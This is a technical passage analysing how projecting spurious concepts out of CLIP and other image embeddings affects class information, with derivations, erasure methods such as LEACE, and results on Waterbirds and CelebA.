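A background usually takes more than one direction to represent. Chuang and colleagues described the backgrounds in Waterbirds with eight prompts, including a forest, an ocean and a port. Principal angles extend the cosine to subspaces spanned by several directions. If the columns of V₁ and V₂ form orthonormal bases for two subspaces, the singular values of V₁ᵀV₂ are the cosines of the principal angles. The largest singular value is the highest cosine between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other.

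Grzywaczewski and colleagues average the squared cosines, which gives 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for perpendicular ones. This average can be low even when the overlap is serious. If two ten-dimensional subspaces share one direction exactly and are otherwise perpendicular, the average is only 0.1. If the shared direction alone distinguishes the classes, removing either subspace removes the whole class signal.

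The largest cosine has the opposite problem, because it increases with the number of directions. Two random ten-dimensional subspaces of a 512-dimensional space typically have a largest cosine of about 0.25. A single class direction has a typical cosine of √(8/512), or about 0.13, with a random eight-dimensional subspace. Using more directions to describe the background therefore increases the overlap expected by chance, so the random baseline needs the same number of directions.

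### Cosines after whitening

Stretching one axis of a space changes the angles between vectors. Whitening removes this dependence by rescaling the embeddings so that they have equal variance in every direction. Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, prove that a measure based on the whitened cosine stays the same under any invertible linear change of coordinates. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the embeddings, and g_c and g_s are the covariances of the embeddings with the class and attribute labels, the squared whitened cosine is

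(g_cᵀ Σ⁻¹ g_s)² / ((g_cᵀ Σ⁻¹ g_c)(g_sᵀ Σ⁻¹ g_s))

Without the square, this is the correlation across the dataset between the best linear predictions of the two labels. It can differ greatly from the raw cosine. Suppose the groups are balanced, the bird and the background each shift the embedding by one unit, and their directions have a raw cosine of 0.6. The whitened cosine is 0.37 if the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, 0.17 if the standard deviation is 0.5, and 0.01 if it is 0.1. When there is little noise, a linear classifier can predict bird and background separately even though their directions overlap.

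Whitening can also create an overlap. Suppose the two shifts are perpendicular, but unrelated variation has a variance of 1 along each and a correlation of 0.6 between them. The whitened cosine is then −0.3. Holstege and colleagues point out that, as a result, LEACE, the erasure method that changes embeddings least, is guaranteed to preserve the covariance with the class only if the directions are perpendicular after whitening.

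The raw contrast cosine is relevant to a frozen classifier because zero-shot CLIP takes dot products in the original coordinates. The whitened cosine is more relevant to a refitted classifier, but whitening gives the near-noise directions as much weight as the others, which magnifies estimation errors in them.

The whitened cosine is especially misleading on skewed data. If a linear classifier can predict both labels almost perfectly, the correlation between its predictions is close to the correlation between the labels, whatever the model's geometry. In the Waterbirds training set, the correlation between the labels is 0.87.

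### Removing one concept and predicting the other

Functional tests measure the damage directly. Pont and Garth erase one concept with LEACE, refit a classifier for the other, and compute

1 − (gain after erasure) / (gain before erasure)

where the gain is the classifier's improvement over the best constant guess. If the gain falls from 0.50 to 0.35, the result is 0.30, meaning that erasing the background cost 30% of the linear information about the bird.

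For classifiers fitted by least squares, this number equals the squared whitened cosine, so it is just as sensitive to skew. It would be about 0.75 on the Waterbirds training set even for a model that represented birds and backgrounds along perpendicular directions and made both easy to recognize. A researcher who didn't account for the skew would wrongly conclude that the model had badly entangled the two.

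Pont and Garth ran erasure experiments on Waterbirds with features from a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, not CLIP. After LEACE, the worst-group accuracy of a refitted classifier fell from 56.5% to 13.7%, while average accuracy fell only from 89.0% to 85.7%. The large worst-group loss could occur without strong overlap in the features, because Pont and Garth fitted the erasure on the skewed training set, where the removed direction would contain a lot of information about the bird in any case.

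The result also depends on whether the classifier is frozen or refitted after the projection. Holstege and colleagues prove that a linear classifier refitted without regularization makes the same predictions after any two projections that remove the same directions. A test that refits the classifier this way therefore can't show whether an oblique projection does less damage than an orthogonal one. A test for zero-shot use has to keep the prompt classifier frozen.

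### Unpredictable overall, predictable within each class

To check whether the erased concept is gone, researchers also train a new classifier to predict it. Any remaining predictability is called leakage. Pont and Garth measured leakage in three ways: with one linear classifier for all images, with a separate linear classifier for each bird class, and with a non-linear classifier (a small neural network). Their scale runs from 0 (guessing) to 100 (perfect prediction).

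| Waterbirds, ResNet-50 features | One linear classifier | Linear, within each class | Non-linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before erasure | 80 | 86 | 80 |
| After iterative null-space projection | below 10 | 61 | 71 |
| After LEACE | below 10 | 72 | 75 |

The usual linear test indicated that both methods had removed nearly all information about the background, but the other two tests showed that most of it was still there. The test set has equal numbers of each bird on land and water, so a classifier that guessed the background from the bird would score 0. The remaining scores must therefore come from the background itself.

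A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose bird and background have perpendicular directions and equal strength, the two classes are equally common, and the label correlation is 0.9. Removing all linear information about the background then means removing s + 0.9c, which leaves c − 0.9s. The four groups have these average positions along the remaining direction:

| | On water | On land |
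|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| Landbird | −1.9 | −0.1 |

In the training data, 95% of water images show waterbirds, so their average position is 0.95 × 0.1 − 0.05 × 1.9 = 0. The average for land images is also zero, so a logistic regression for the background gives this direction no weight. But among waterbirds, a cut-off at 1 separates the two backgrounds, and a cut-off at −1 does the same for landbirds. The erasure has removed one mixture of bird and background and left another. A linear classifier fitted to balanced data could again separate the backgrounds, because the averages for water and land would then be −0.9 and 0.9.

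In *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022) describe a related case with four clusters, one in each quadrant of a plane. Clusters in opposite quadrants have the same value of the hidden attribute, so no straight line separates the values. But a four-class classifier can identify the quadrant, and its predictions then reveal the attribute. They prove that, under certain assumptions, this can't happen with a two-class classifier. An erasure that seems safe for waterbirds versus landbirds may therefore fail when the same embeddings are used to classify many species.

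Non-linear leakage is hard to remove without damaging class information. In Pont and Garth's experiment, KRaM, a non-linear erasure method, reduced non-linear leakage to 41 and within-class leakage to 45, but worst-group accuracy was then only 9%.

### A protocol for measuring overlap

The following steps would avoid most of these problems:

1. Collect images of every combination of class and attribute, and give the group averages equal weight. Set aside some images from each group for testing. Ten images per group is too few, because noise makes estimated directions look more perpendicular than they are. With as much variation as in UrbanCars, a true overlap of 0.40 would come out at about 0.28. With 100 images per group, it would be 0.38.
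2. Compute contrast directions for the class and the attribute, once from images and once from prompts. Report the two cosines separately, along with the cosine between the text and image estimates of each concept.
3. Shuffle the attribute labels within each class, recompute the image cosine many times, and report where the real value falls in this distribution. For prompts, use contrasts between unrelated concepts as the baseline.
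4. Remove the attribute direction and measure class accuracy in each group on the images set aside, with both a frozen and a refitted classifier. Compare the loss with that from removing the same number of random directions, and check whether the attribute is still predictable within each class.

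## When projection removes class information: the algebra

Projecting out a background direction can remove class information because the true class and background directions overlap (κ), or because the estimated background direction contains some of the class direction (contamination, α). Contamination usually does more harm. In the model below, an overlap of 0.4 lowers worst-group accuracy by two points when the background direction is estimated perfectly, while a contamination of 0.5 lowers it by 17 points even when the true directions are perpendicular.

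The calculations use the same simple model as before,

x = y·c + a·s + noise

with bird label y and background label a. The directions c and s may now overlap, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. If a linear score lies on the correct side of the cut-off by m on average and has standard deviation τ, it is right with probability Φ(m/τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With κ = 0, a classifier that uses only c is right 84% of the time in every group, because Φ(1) = 0.84.

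### When the background direction is exact

Projecting out s turns c into c − κs, which has squared length 1 − κ². The projection therefore removes a fraction κ² of c's squared length, which is 4% at κ = 0.2, 16% at 0.4 and 81% at 0.9. *Hidden, not Deleted* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) states the same result for any two features that share a representation.

Accuracy depends on the length of the class signal rather than its squared length. Relative to the noise, the signal shrinks by a factor of √(1 − κ²), a loss of 2%, 8% and 56% for the same three overlaps, so moderate overlap does fairly little damage.

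The sign of κ makes no difference, so projection does as much damage when two features point in opposite directions as when they point in the same direction. Samanta and colleagues tested the opposite case with two features that lie along one axis in a small autoencoder, which compresses 16 features into four dimensions. Removing one feature's direction more than doubled the reconstruction error for the other, from 0.020 to 0.046. LEACE raised the error almost as much, to 0.044, because no linear edit can remove one end of an axis and keep the other.

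Projection doesn't change the scores of a linear classifier that already ignores the background. If its weights w are perpendicular to s, then w · Px = w · x for every image. Conversely, any linear classifier on the projected embeddings gives the same scores as some linear classifier on the original embeddings that ignores s. After refitting, the only loss therefore comes from ignoring s, which a linear classifier free of background influence has to do with or without a projection.

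Projection can lower average accuracy even when κ is zero. Suppose unrelated variation moves the bird and background coordinates together, with a correlation of 0.6. A classifier can then cancel some of the noise by subtracting 0.3 times the background coordinate from the bird coordinate, which raises average accuracy from 84% to 86% but lowers worst-group accuracy to 79%. Projection removes the background coordinate, so the classifier can no longer make this correction. A small fall in average accuracy after projection is therefore weak evidence that the bird and background directions overlap.

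Suppose the class prompts give a frozen classifier the weights βc + s, where β is the weight on the bird feature c relative to the background feature s. Projecting out s leaves β(c − κs), which has the same direction for every positive β. In this model, that direction gives the best linear classifier that ignores the background, so a frozen classifier does as well as a refitted one. Real prompt contrasts also have components outside the plane of c and s. The projection does not change these, so they gain influence relative to the bird feature.

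A frozen classifier can also lose accuracy because the projection shifts its scores relative to its cut-off. The projection changes the score of image x by −(w · s)(s · x), so if w · s and the average s · x are both nonzero, the average score moves towards one class. For example, if w · s is 0.2 and the average s · x is 0.05, the average score falls by 0.01, which matters if the two class scores usually differ by only 0.02. This shift removes no class information, and a refitted classifier would correct it with its intercept. *LEACE* avoids the shift by applying its projection only to each embedding's deviation from the average.

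Removing more directions removes more of c. In d dimensions, removing k random directions takes away k/d of the squared length of c on average. With d = 512, that is 1.6% for eight directions and 20% for 100.

### When the estimated direction contains some of the class

Suppose now that c and s are perpendicular, but the estimated background direction is s + αc. For an image with bird coordinate h_core and background coordinate h_spurious, projecting out this direction changes the bird coordinate to

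(h_core − α·h_spurious) / (1 + α²)

The background coordinate becomes −α times the same quantity. Only one mixture of bird and background survives in the plane.

The formula explains why the bird coordinate of a landbird over water fell by 27%, from 0.3 to 0.220, in the earlier example from Adila and colleagues. The division by 1 + α² accounts for only about one percentage point of the fall, and the leaked background accounts for the other 26.

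For small α, projection removes a fraction of roughly α² of the class signal and mixes in a fraction of roughly α of the background signal, with the opposite sign. An estimate with α = 0.1 therefore removes 1% of the bird coordinate and adds 10% of the background coordinate with its sign flipped. Most of the harm from contamination comes from this added background signal.

The contamination in the example is also unusual, because it mixes landbird into the water direction. Data in which waterbirds usually appear on water would mix in waterbird instead. If the direction is 0.9 water + 0.1 waterbird, the landbird coordinate rises to 0.37 for a landbird over water and falls to 0.22 for a landbird over land. Realistic contamination thus helps birds on unusual backgrounds and hurts birds on their usual backgrounds, where the background used to help.

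Lu, Chai and Wang (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot Multimodal Models*, provide a model for calculating the effect on accuracy. The bird and background coordinates are independent and normally distributed around +1 or −1, and all four groups have equal weight. Lu and colleagues write the estimated background direction as (1, α) and the class weights from the prompts as (1, β), with the background coordinate first. After the projection, the frozen classifier's score is proportional to

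(β − α)(h_core − α·h_spurious)

If both variances are 1 and α is below β, the score is right with probability Φ((1 − α)/√(1 + α²)) for birds on their usual background and Φ((1 + α)/√(1 + α²)) for birds on the other background.

| Contamination α | Usual background | Unusual background |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 84% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 91% |
| 0.9 | 53% | 92% |

For a difference of means, α equals the label correlation ρ, so data with ρ = 0.9 gives α = 0.9. Projecting out this direction leaves accuracy on waterbirds on water barely above chance.

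A stronger background lowers α, but each image then has proportionally more background to leak, so the total leak is the same.

Lu and colleagues print a different formula. The numerators agree, since theirs factors into (1 − α)(β − α), but their denominator contains 1 + αβ where direct calculation gives β − α, which cancels the same factor in the numerator. At α = 0, the printed formula gives a worst-group accuracy of Φ(β), or 98% for β = 2. The accuracy should be Φ(1), or 84%, for every positive β, because an exact projection leaves the score β·h_core, and multiplying a score by a positive number doesn't change its sign. The error doesn't affect their main point about projection, that worst-group accuracy falls quickly as the background estimate gets worse.

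If α is greater than β, the factor β − α is negative and the frozen classifier's answers reverse. With β = 0.4 and α = 0.5, accuracy is 33% on usual backgrounds and 9% on unusual ones. This reversal requires class prompts that respond much more to the background than to the bird. Refitting the classifier would restore the sign.

### When projection helps and when it hurts

Before the projection, the class prompts contain 1/β units of background per unit of bird. Their worst-group accuracy is Φ((1 − 1/β)/√(1 + 1/β²)), the same function as before with 1/β in place of α. So, as long as α is below β, the projection raises worst-group accuracy only if α is less than 1/β, which means the background estimate must contain less bird than the class prompts contain background.

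In the earlier made-up example of caption statistics, the class contrast contained 0.7 units of background per unit of bird, and the background contrast contained 0.02 units of bird per unit of background. Projecting out the background contrast raises worst-group accuracy from 60% to 84%. Projecting out a difference of means from the skewed Waterbirds training set instead, with α = 0.84, lowers it from 60% to 55%. The two cases differ only in the estimate of the background direction.

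When there is both overlap and contamination, the surviving direction n is perpendicular to s + αc. It follows that n · s = −α(n · c), so the background leaks in at the same rate α whatever the overlap. The overlap only weakens the signal. Worst-group accuracy becomes

Φ( (1 − α)√(1 − κ²) / √(1 + α² + 2ακ) )

| | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| κ = 0 | 84% | 67% | 53% |
| κ = 0.4 | 82% | 64% | 52% |
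| κ = 0.9 | 67% | 56% | 51% |

When the features are perpendicular, a contamination of 0.5 in the estimated direction is as harmful as an overlap of 0.9 between the features when the direction is exact. Overlaps measured in image embeddings averaged about 0.1, and at that level removing an exact direction causes negligible loss. If those averages apply to the pair in question, large losses after a projection are more likely to come from error in the estimated direction than from overlap between the features.

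Random errors in the estimate damage class information less than systematic contamination does. Adila and colleagues show that when the estimate contains small random amounts of every other concept, the expected amount of background left after removal grows with the number of concepts and the variance of these errors. With 100 other concepts, each mixed in with a standard deviation of 0.05 per unit of background, their bound on this amount is 25% of the original background. The errors are as likely to be positive as negative, so they don't consistently favor one class. But the theorem assumes that the errors average to zero, which is not true of estimates from correlated labels.

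### Repeated projection and clean classifiers

Contamination can even harm a classifier that didn't use the background. If the frozen weights are exactly c, projecting out s + αc changes them to (c − αs)/(1 + α²), which depend on the background. Suppose α = 0.5 and a waterbird on obvious water has a bird coordinate of 0.3 and a background coordinate of 0.7. The original classifier classifies it correctly, but after the projection its score is proportional to 0.3 − 0.35, so it is misclassified as a landbird. Kumar and colleagues illustrate the same reversal with profession as the class and gender as the concept to remove.

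They also prove that later projections can't undo this mixing. After the first step, the plane of c and s contains only the direction c − αs. This direction still carries some background information, so a second classifier trained to predict the background may use it. Projecting out that classifier's weights then removes at least part of the remaining bird information, and all of it if the weights lie entirely in the plane.

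In general, each projection shortens the embeddings unless its direction lies within the span of the earlier ones. A single contaminated projection distorts the class information, and a long enough series can erase it by reducing the embeddings to zero.

This also makes a common test unreliable. Researchers sometimes remove a concept and treat a fall in accuracy as evidence that the classifier was using it. Kumar and colleagues point out that accuracy can fall even if the classifier never used the concept. They recommend first testing a removal method on such a classifier, to check that the method doesn't make the classifier start using the concept.

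### What linear guardedness costs

*LEACE* proves that linear guardedness is equivalent to the classes having equal means, in this case that the water and land images have the same average embedding.

One direction of the proof uses Jensen's inequality. For a convex loss, a linear classifier's average loss on the water images is at least its loss at their average position, and the same holds for the land images. If the two averages coincide, the classifier therefore can't do better than giving every image the same prediction. Conversely, if the averages differ, a small weight along their difference improves on a constant prediction under cross-entropy loss.

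For a yes-or-no attribute, a projection therefore achieves guardedness exactly when it removes the difference of means. On skewed data, the background usually seen with a class must then lower any useful linear score for that class. Suppose waterbirds make up 95% of the water images and 5% of the land images, and let d be the average gap in score between waterbirds and landbirds on the same background. Waterbirds raise the average score of the water images by 0.95d and that of the land images by 0.05d. Guardedness requires the two averages to be equal, so birds on water must score 0.9d lower than birds of the same class on land.

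*Erasing the Wrong Thing* proves a general version of this result that applies to every linear score, refitted or not, and at any angle between c and s.

The same paper derives how much this should lower AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. It assumes normally distributed scores with the same variance and class gap in each group. If the AUROC is 0.95 among birds on the same background, the formula gives about 0.57, barely better than chance, for the common groups (waterbirds on water against landbirds on land) and over 0.99 for the rare ones (waterbirds on land against landbirds on water).

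The prediction was fairly accurate for 85 pairs of CelebA attributes in image embeddings from CLIP, SigLIP and two image-only models, DINOv2 and MAE. The paper used LEACE to erase one attribute of each pair, then refitted a linear classifier for the other. Cross-group comparisons are those between images that differ in the erased attribute. Estimates made before the erasure explained 92% to 96% of the variation between pairs in the loss on these comparisons. This loss lowered overall AUROC by only 0.011 to 0.014 on average, but by 0.031 to 0.039 in the third of pairs with the strongest associations.

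The association between the class and the erased attribute was much stronger in a medical example. The task was to detect a collapsed lung in chest X-rays, and the erased attribute was the presence of a chest tube, which doctors use to treat the condition. The lung had collapsed in about 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without. With embeddings from RAD-DINO, an encoder trained on chest X-rays, erasing the tube attribute lowered the AUROC of a refitted linear classifier from 0.907 to 0.731. Before the erasure, collapsed lungs were easier to detect in images with a tube than in images without one. Afterward, they were harder to detect in images with a tube, as the algebra predicts.

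A small neural network's accuracy fell only from 0.918 to 0.897 on the same task, so most of the class information was still in the embeddings, but linear classifiers could no longer use it. A fall in a linear classifier's accuracy therefore does not necessarily mean that class information was destroyed.

Nonlinear erasure faces the same conflict. If the edited embedding is independent of the background while class and background labels are correlated, any score that carries class information must depend on the background within at least one class. In a synthetic test, *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) made one feature increasingly dependent on the erased concept and kept two others independent. The independent features stayed almost perfectly recoverable, while the dependent one gradually became less recoverable.

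However, erasure can do less damage when a model has better representations. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) found that its nonlinear erasure method preserved more task information in more capable models, whose representations were better disentangled.

### Why refitting makes the choice of projection irrelevant

Holstege and colleagues give a short proof that a linear classifier refitted without regularization makes the same predictions no matter which projection removes a given subspace.

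Let A and B be two projections that remove the same subspace. Bx differs from x only by a vector that A also removes, so ABx = Ax, and likewise BAx = Bx. Each edited embedding is therefore a linear function of the other, and every classifier on one version has a counterpart on the other that gives the same scores. If the training loss has a unique minimum, classifiers trained on the two versions make the same predictions. How much linear class information is lost depends only on the removed subspace.

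The theorem assumes no regularization and a unique minimum, and these conditions often fail in practice. Regularization penalizes long weight vectors, and the matching classifiers usually have weight vectors of different lengths, so the choice of projection matters again. Logistic regression has no unique minimum when a linear classifier can separate the training data perfectly, because lengthening that classifier's weight vector always lowers the loss. Perfect separation is a realistic possibility with 768 dimensions and a small training set.

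The effect on a frozen classifier also depends on what the projection keeps unchanged. Suppose the estimated direction is s + αc and the class weights are βc + s. An orthogonal projection and an oblique projection that keeps c unchanged both leave the mixture h_core − α·h_spurious. The frozen classifier gives this mixture a weight of (β − α)/(1 + α²) after the orthogonal projection and β after the oblique one.

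With β = 2 and α = 0.5, these weights are 1.2 and 2. The orthogonal projection therefore weakens the bird's influence by 40% relative to everything else in the embedding, while the oblique one doesn't weaken it. Keeping c also prevents the answers from reversing when α is greater than β. An oblique projection can therefore preserve the class's influence on a frozen classifier. But the background still leaks into the bird coordinate at the rate α under both projections, because neither corrects a contaminated estimate.

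### How rescaling strengthens other associations

A projection shortens an embedding, and cosine similarity divides by the embedding's length. Gerych and colleagues show that this unintentionally strengthens the embedding's associations with other concepts.

Let v be an embedding, P_C v the part that the projection removes, and d a unit vector perpendicular to the removed subspace. The inner product of v with d stays the same, because the removed part has none of d in it. But the length falls from ‖v‖ to ‖v − P_C v‖, so the cosine with d grows by a factor of

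‖v‖ / ‖v − P_C v‖

If v has a cosine of 0.6 with the removed subspace, its length falls to 0.8 and its association with every direction perpendicular to that subspace grows by 25%. A query about dogs that was closer to "labrador" than to "pit bull" by 0.04 is now closer by 0.05. If the breed directions overlap with the removed subspace, a second term can add to or offset this increase.

Rescaling a search query multiplies every image's score by the same number, so it can't change the order of the results, but the factor still describes a real change. If images vary equally in all directions, the cosine between a query and a breed direction equals the correlation, across images, between their scores for the query and their coordinates along the breed direction. Once the background no longer affects the ranking, breed accounts for a larger part of it.

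In zero-shot classification, only rescaling the class prompts can change the predicted class. The cosines that Chuang and colleagues published for Waterbirds illustrate the size of this effect. If the land and water prompts have a cosine of 0.80 with each other, projecting both out removes 57% of the landbird prompt's squared length and 51% of the waterbird prompt's. Rescaling then multiplies what is left of the landbird prompt by 1.53 and what is left of the waterbird prompt by 1.43, so an image that matched both equally well before rescaling is classified as a landbird.

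Projecting out only the contrast between the two background prompts gives factors of 1.010 and 1.003. This avoids nearly all of the shortening, because most of it comes from the component that all the prompts share, which has little to do with land or water.

### Expected damage by condition

The accuracies in this table assume the simple model with a class signal of one standard deviation.

| Condition | Frozen classifier | Refitted linear classifier |
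|---|---|---|
| Exact direction, κ = 0 | No loss of class signal, but the cut-off may shift | No loss beyond the price of ignoring s |
| Exact direction, κ = 0.4 | Signal falls by 8%, worst group from 84% to 82% | Same |
| Exact direction, κ = 0.9 | Signal falls by 56%, worst group from 84% to 67% | Same |
| κ = 1 or −1 | Class signal disappears | Class signal disappears |
| Perpendicular features, α = 0.5 | Background counts in reverse, worst group at 67% | Same |
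| α greater than β | Answers reverse | Sign recovers, but background still counts in reverse |
| Guardedness on labels with correlation ρ | Background counts in reverse, by ρ times the class gap | Same |
| Repeated projection with contaminated directions | Class signal may disappear | Class signal may disappear |
| Rescaled class prompts | One class gains an advantage | Not applicable |

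## What projection did to accuracy in experiments on CLIP

In most published experiments on CLIP, projecting out the background or gender raised accuracy for the group that CLIP handled worst. In a few, it lowered that accuracy, once by half, and most of these failures involved directions taken from text prompts. Even the studies from 2025 used CLIP encoders of the kind that OpenAI released in 2021, so newer encoders such as SigLIP 2 may behave differently.

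Accuracies can be compared safely only within a study, because the baselines differ between studies. With a ViT-L/14 encoder and no projection, zero-shot worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds is 45.3% in the experiments by Chuang and colleagues and 27.3% in those by Adila and colleagues. This gap is larger than the effect of many projections, and different class prompts probably explain much of it.

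### Losing a helpful background is not damage

Because water helps CLIP recognize waterbirds, removing the background should lower accuracy for waterbirds on water even if everything about the bird survives.

Dai and Joshi showed this without editing any embeddings. They used the bird outlines that come with Waterbirds to erase the background from each image, then classified both versions with the prompts "a photo of a landbird" and "a photo of a waterbird". Accuracy rose for landbirds on water and waterbirds on land. It changed relatively little for landbirds on land, but it fell for waterbirds on water with all three encoders they tested.

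The simple model from the previous section gives a rough size for this effect. Suppose the bird alone puts the score on the correct side of the cut-off by one standard deviation of the noise, and the background adds or subtracts half a standard deviation. Accuracy is then 93% on usual backgrounds and 69% on unusual ones. Removing the background's contribution completely gives 84% on both, so accuracy on usual backgrounds falls by nine points even though no information about the bird was removed.

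In this example, the average accuracy over the two backgrounds rises from 81% to 84%. In the model, the average always rises if the bird alone puts the score on the correct side of the cut-off. So when each class has equally many images on both backgrounds, as in the Waterbirds test set, a fall in a class's average accuracy needs another explanation. The projection may have removed bird information or shifted the scores relative to the cut-off.

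Published averages often don't give the two backgrounds equal weight. In Dai and Joshi's experiments, a trained classifier got 72.27% of its worst group right. That percentage fits one of the two waterbird groups, each of which has 642 of the 5,794 test images. The classifier's accuracy over all test images could then be at most 96.9%, but they report an average of 97.83%. They probably weighted each group by its share of the skewed training set. Such an average should fall when a projection removes background information that helps the classifier.

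Images with the background erased provide a better benchmark. If a projection removes only the background, accuracy on the projected embeddings should be close to accuracy on the erased images. The benchmark is imperfect because a bird on a blank background is an unusual photograph, so CLIP may embed the bird differently.

### Projecting out text prompts

Chuang and colleagues tested plain orthogonal projection on text embeddings. For Waterbirds, they projected eight background prompts out of the class prompts. For CelebA, they projected out six gender prompts, such as "A photo of a man". They also tested a calibrated version of the projection. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

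| Encoder and dataset | No projection | Plain projection | Calibrated projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14, Waterbirds | 45.3% | 61.4% | 68.8% |
| ViT-L/14, CelebA | 72.8% | 71.1% | 76.1% |
| ResNet-50, Waterbirds | 39.6% | 48.1% | 74.0% |
| ResNet-50, CelebA | 75.9% | 61.4% | 82.2% |

Plain projection helped on Waterbirds but not on CelebA, although the drop in accuracy on CelebA with ViT-L/14 was tiny. The percentages are consistent with a worst group of 180 blond men, of whom CLIP would have classified 131 correctly before the projection and 128 after.

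The much larger fall with ResNet-50 is also doubtful, because the worst-group accuracy, average accuracy and gap (61.4%, 86.4% and 25.0 points) are identical to those for Waterbirds with ViT-L/14. One set was probably copied by mistake.

The group sizes suggest that the CelebA numbers are the wrong ones. No whole number of correct answers out of 180 rounds to 61.4%, so the worst group can't be blond men. It can't be dark-haired men or dark-haired women either, because those groups are so large that 61.4% accuracy in either would pull the average below 86.4%. That leaves blond women, which would mean that CLIP recognized blond hair better on men than on women. On Waterbirds, 394 correct answers out of 642 does round to 61.4%. However, a second table in the paper repeats the CelebA numbers for ResNet-50.

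This arithmetic isn't conclusive, so neither result is strong evidence by itself. Two other experiments, described below, support a gain on Waterbirds. Worst-group accuracy rose by 8.5 and 10.9 points when text directions were removed from the image embeddings of similar encoders.

### Calibrating the projection with pairs of prompts

Chuang and colleagues suspected that a few prompts alone describe an attribute too imprecisely. Their calibration adds pairs of prompts that name the same class with different attributes, such as "a landbird with land background" and "a landbird with water background". After a good projection, the two embeddings in each pair should be nearly the same.

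They look for a matrix P that stays close to the plain projection P₀ and also makes the projected pairs similar. The solution is

P = P₀ (I + (λ/n) Σ (zᵢ − zⱼ)(zᵢ − zⱼ)ᵀ)⁻¹

where zᵢ and zⱼ are the embeddings in a pair, n is the number of pairs, and λ sets the strength of the calibration. The inverse shrinks an embedding along the directions in which the pairs differ. With a single pair that differs by a vector of length δ, it multiplies the component along that vector by 1/(1 + λδ²).

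At λ = 1,000, the setting used in the experiments, calibration removes the difference between paired prompts almost completely. If the prompts in a pair are 0.55 apart, as "male doctor" and "female doctor" roughly were, only 0.3% of the component along their difference remains. Even along a direction that accounts for 1% of the squared difference between the pairs, the component shrinks by about three quarters. The calibrated version therefore removes more directions than plain projection does, and the extra ones come from contrasts in which the class stays the same.

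Holding the class constant should reduce contamination (α) for the same reason it does with images. The results fit this explanation, since calibration gave the highest worst-group accuracy in all four tests. On CelebA with ViT-L/14, projection without calibration classified three fewer blond men correctly than no projection, while calibrated projection classified six more.

On Waterbirds with ResNet-50, average accuracy rose from 77.3% without projection to 83.6% with plain projection, but only to 78.7% with calibration. Raising λ from 200 to 1,000 increased worst-group accuracy from 71.8% to 74.0% and reduced average accuracy from 80.8% to 78.7%. Part of the loss in average accuracy may occur because the model gets less help from the birds' usual backgrounds.

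Chuang and colleagues also tried calibration with pairs of prompts that left out the class names and had the form "a photo of a [spurious attribute]". With ResNet-50, worst-group accuracy was only 57.5% on Waterbirds and 52.8% on CelebA. The CelebA figure is far below the 75.9% without any projection, so projecting out gender prompts can lower worst-group accuracy on that dataset even if the 61.4% is a misprint.

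In this test, calibration raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 48.1% to 57.5%. If the pairs had consisted of the same prompts that plain projection removes, calibration would have changed nothing, because it would have acted only on components that P₀ deletes anyway. The prompts must therefore have differed, and the gain apparently came from describing the same backgrounds in different words.

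### Background prompts and background photographs

Dai and Joshi compared text and images as sources for the background direction. They projected a background vector out of each image embedding and classified the result with either the class prompts or a linear classifier trained on unedited Waterbirds embeddings, keeping both classifiers frozen. In most tests they chose the vector to match the image's background, for example removing a "land" vector from the embedding of a bird on land.

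The table gives worst-group accuracy with a CLIP vision transformer and one background vector per image.

| Vector projected out | Class prompts | Trained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.67% | 72.27% |
| Matching general prompt ("a photo of land" or "waterbody") | 17.45% | not tested |
| Matching specific prompt (ocean, lake, forest or bamboo forest) | 46.57% | not tested |
| Random photograph of any place | 42.68% | 70.09% |
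| Random photograph of land or water, to match | 54.83% | 81.93% |
| Random photograph of the same type of place | 57.94% | 84.27% |
| The image's actual background | 55.45% | 88.16% |

The general prompt halved worst-group accuracy, while the image's actual background raised it by 20 points. A ResNet version of CLIP showed the same pattern with the class prompts. Its worst-group accuracy fell from 36.14% to 26.64% with the general prompt and rose to 75.23% with the actual background.

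The general prompt's failure is evidence about the text embeddings, because if an image has a positive cosine with a vector, projecting that vector out lowers the image's score most for the class prompt closest to the vector.

The percentages are consistent with waterbirds on land being the worst group, with 229 of 642 images classified correctly before the projection and 112 after. These images almost certainly have a positive cosine similarity with "a photo of land", so the waterbird prompt must be closer to that phrase than the landbird prompt is.

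Chuang and colleagues used different wording and measured the opposite. Their landbird prompt was closer to "This is a land background" than their waterbird prompt was. So a small change of wording can reverse which class prompt is closer to a background prompt. A prompt such as "a photo of a forest" may have worked better because "landbird" is a rare word and "land" can mean soil, property or a country.

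This result is weak evidence that CLIP's image encoder mixes birds with backgrounds, because photographs of backgrounds gave directions that helped with the same image embeddings and class prompts. It is strong evidence that a plausible text prompt can give a harmful direction, so prompts should be checked on labelled images before use.

The trained classifier did almost as well with the actual backgrounds projected out as it did when Dai and Joshi erased them from the pixels. It got 566 of the 642 images in its worst group right with projection and 585 with erasure. If the classifier was the same in both tests, projection lowered worst-group accuracy by at most a few points, whether by damaging information about the bird or by leaving some background behind. The gap was larger for the ResNet version, which scored 79.28% with projection and 87.23% with erasure.

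Removing more vectors, from ten random photographs of matching land or water, brought the trained classifier's worst-group accuracy to 87.07% but lowered its average from 97.83% to 93.45%. Erasing the backgrounds lowered the average only to 97.69%, so losing a helpful background explains little of that fall. Removing the photographs' vectors probably also removed some bird information, or shifted the scores relative to the cut-off.

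All the matched tests require knowing each image's background, which users normally don't know. Projecting out 20 random nature photographs doesn't require this, and it raised the trained classifier's worst-group accuracy to 82.40%. For the ResNet version, the same procedure raised worst-group accuracy only from 61.37% to 62.77% and lowered average accuracy by more than six points.

### Nonsense text also raises accuracy

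Dai and Joshi trained a linear classifier for blond hair on CelebA and projected various vectors out of the image embeddings. One of the vectors was a control that most studies lack, the embedding of a meaningless string of letters and digits.

| Vector projected out | Worst group | Average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.22% | 94.78% |
| Meaningless string | 61.67% | 93.95% |
| Prompt for the opposite gender | 61.67% | 93.79% |
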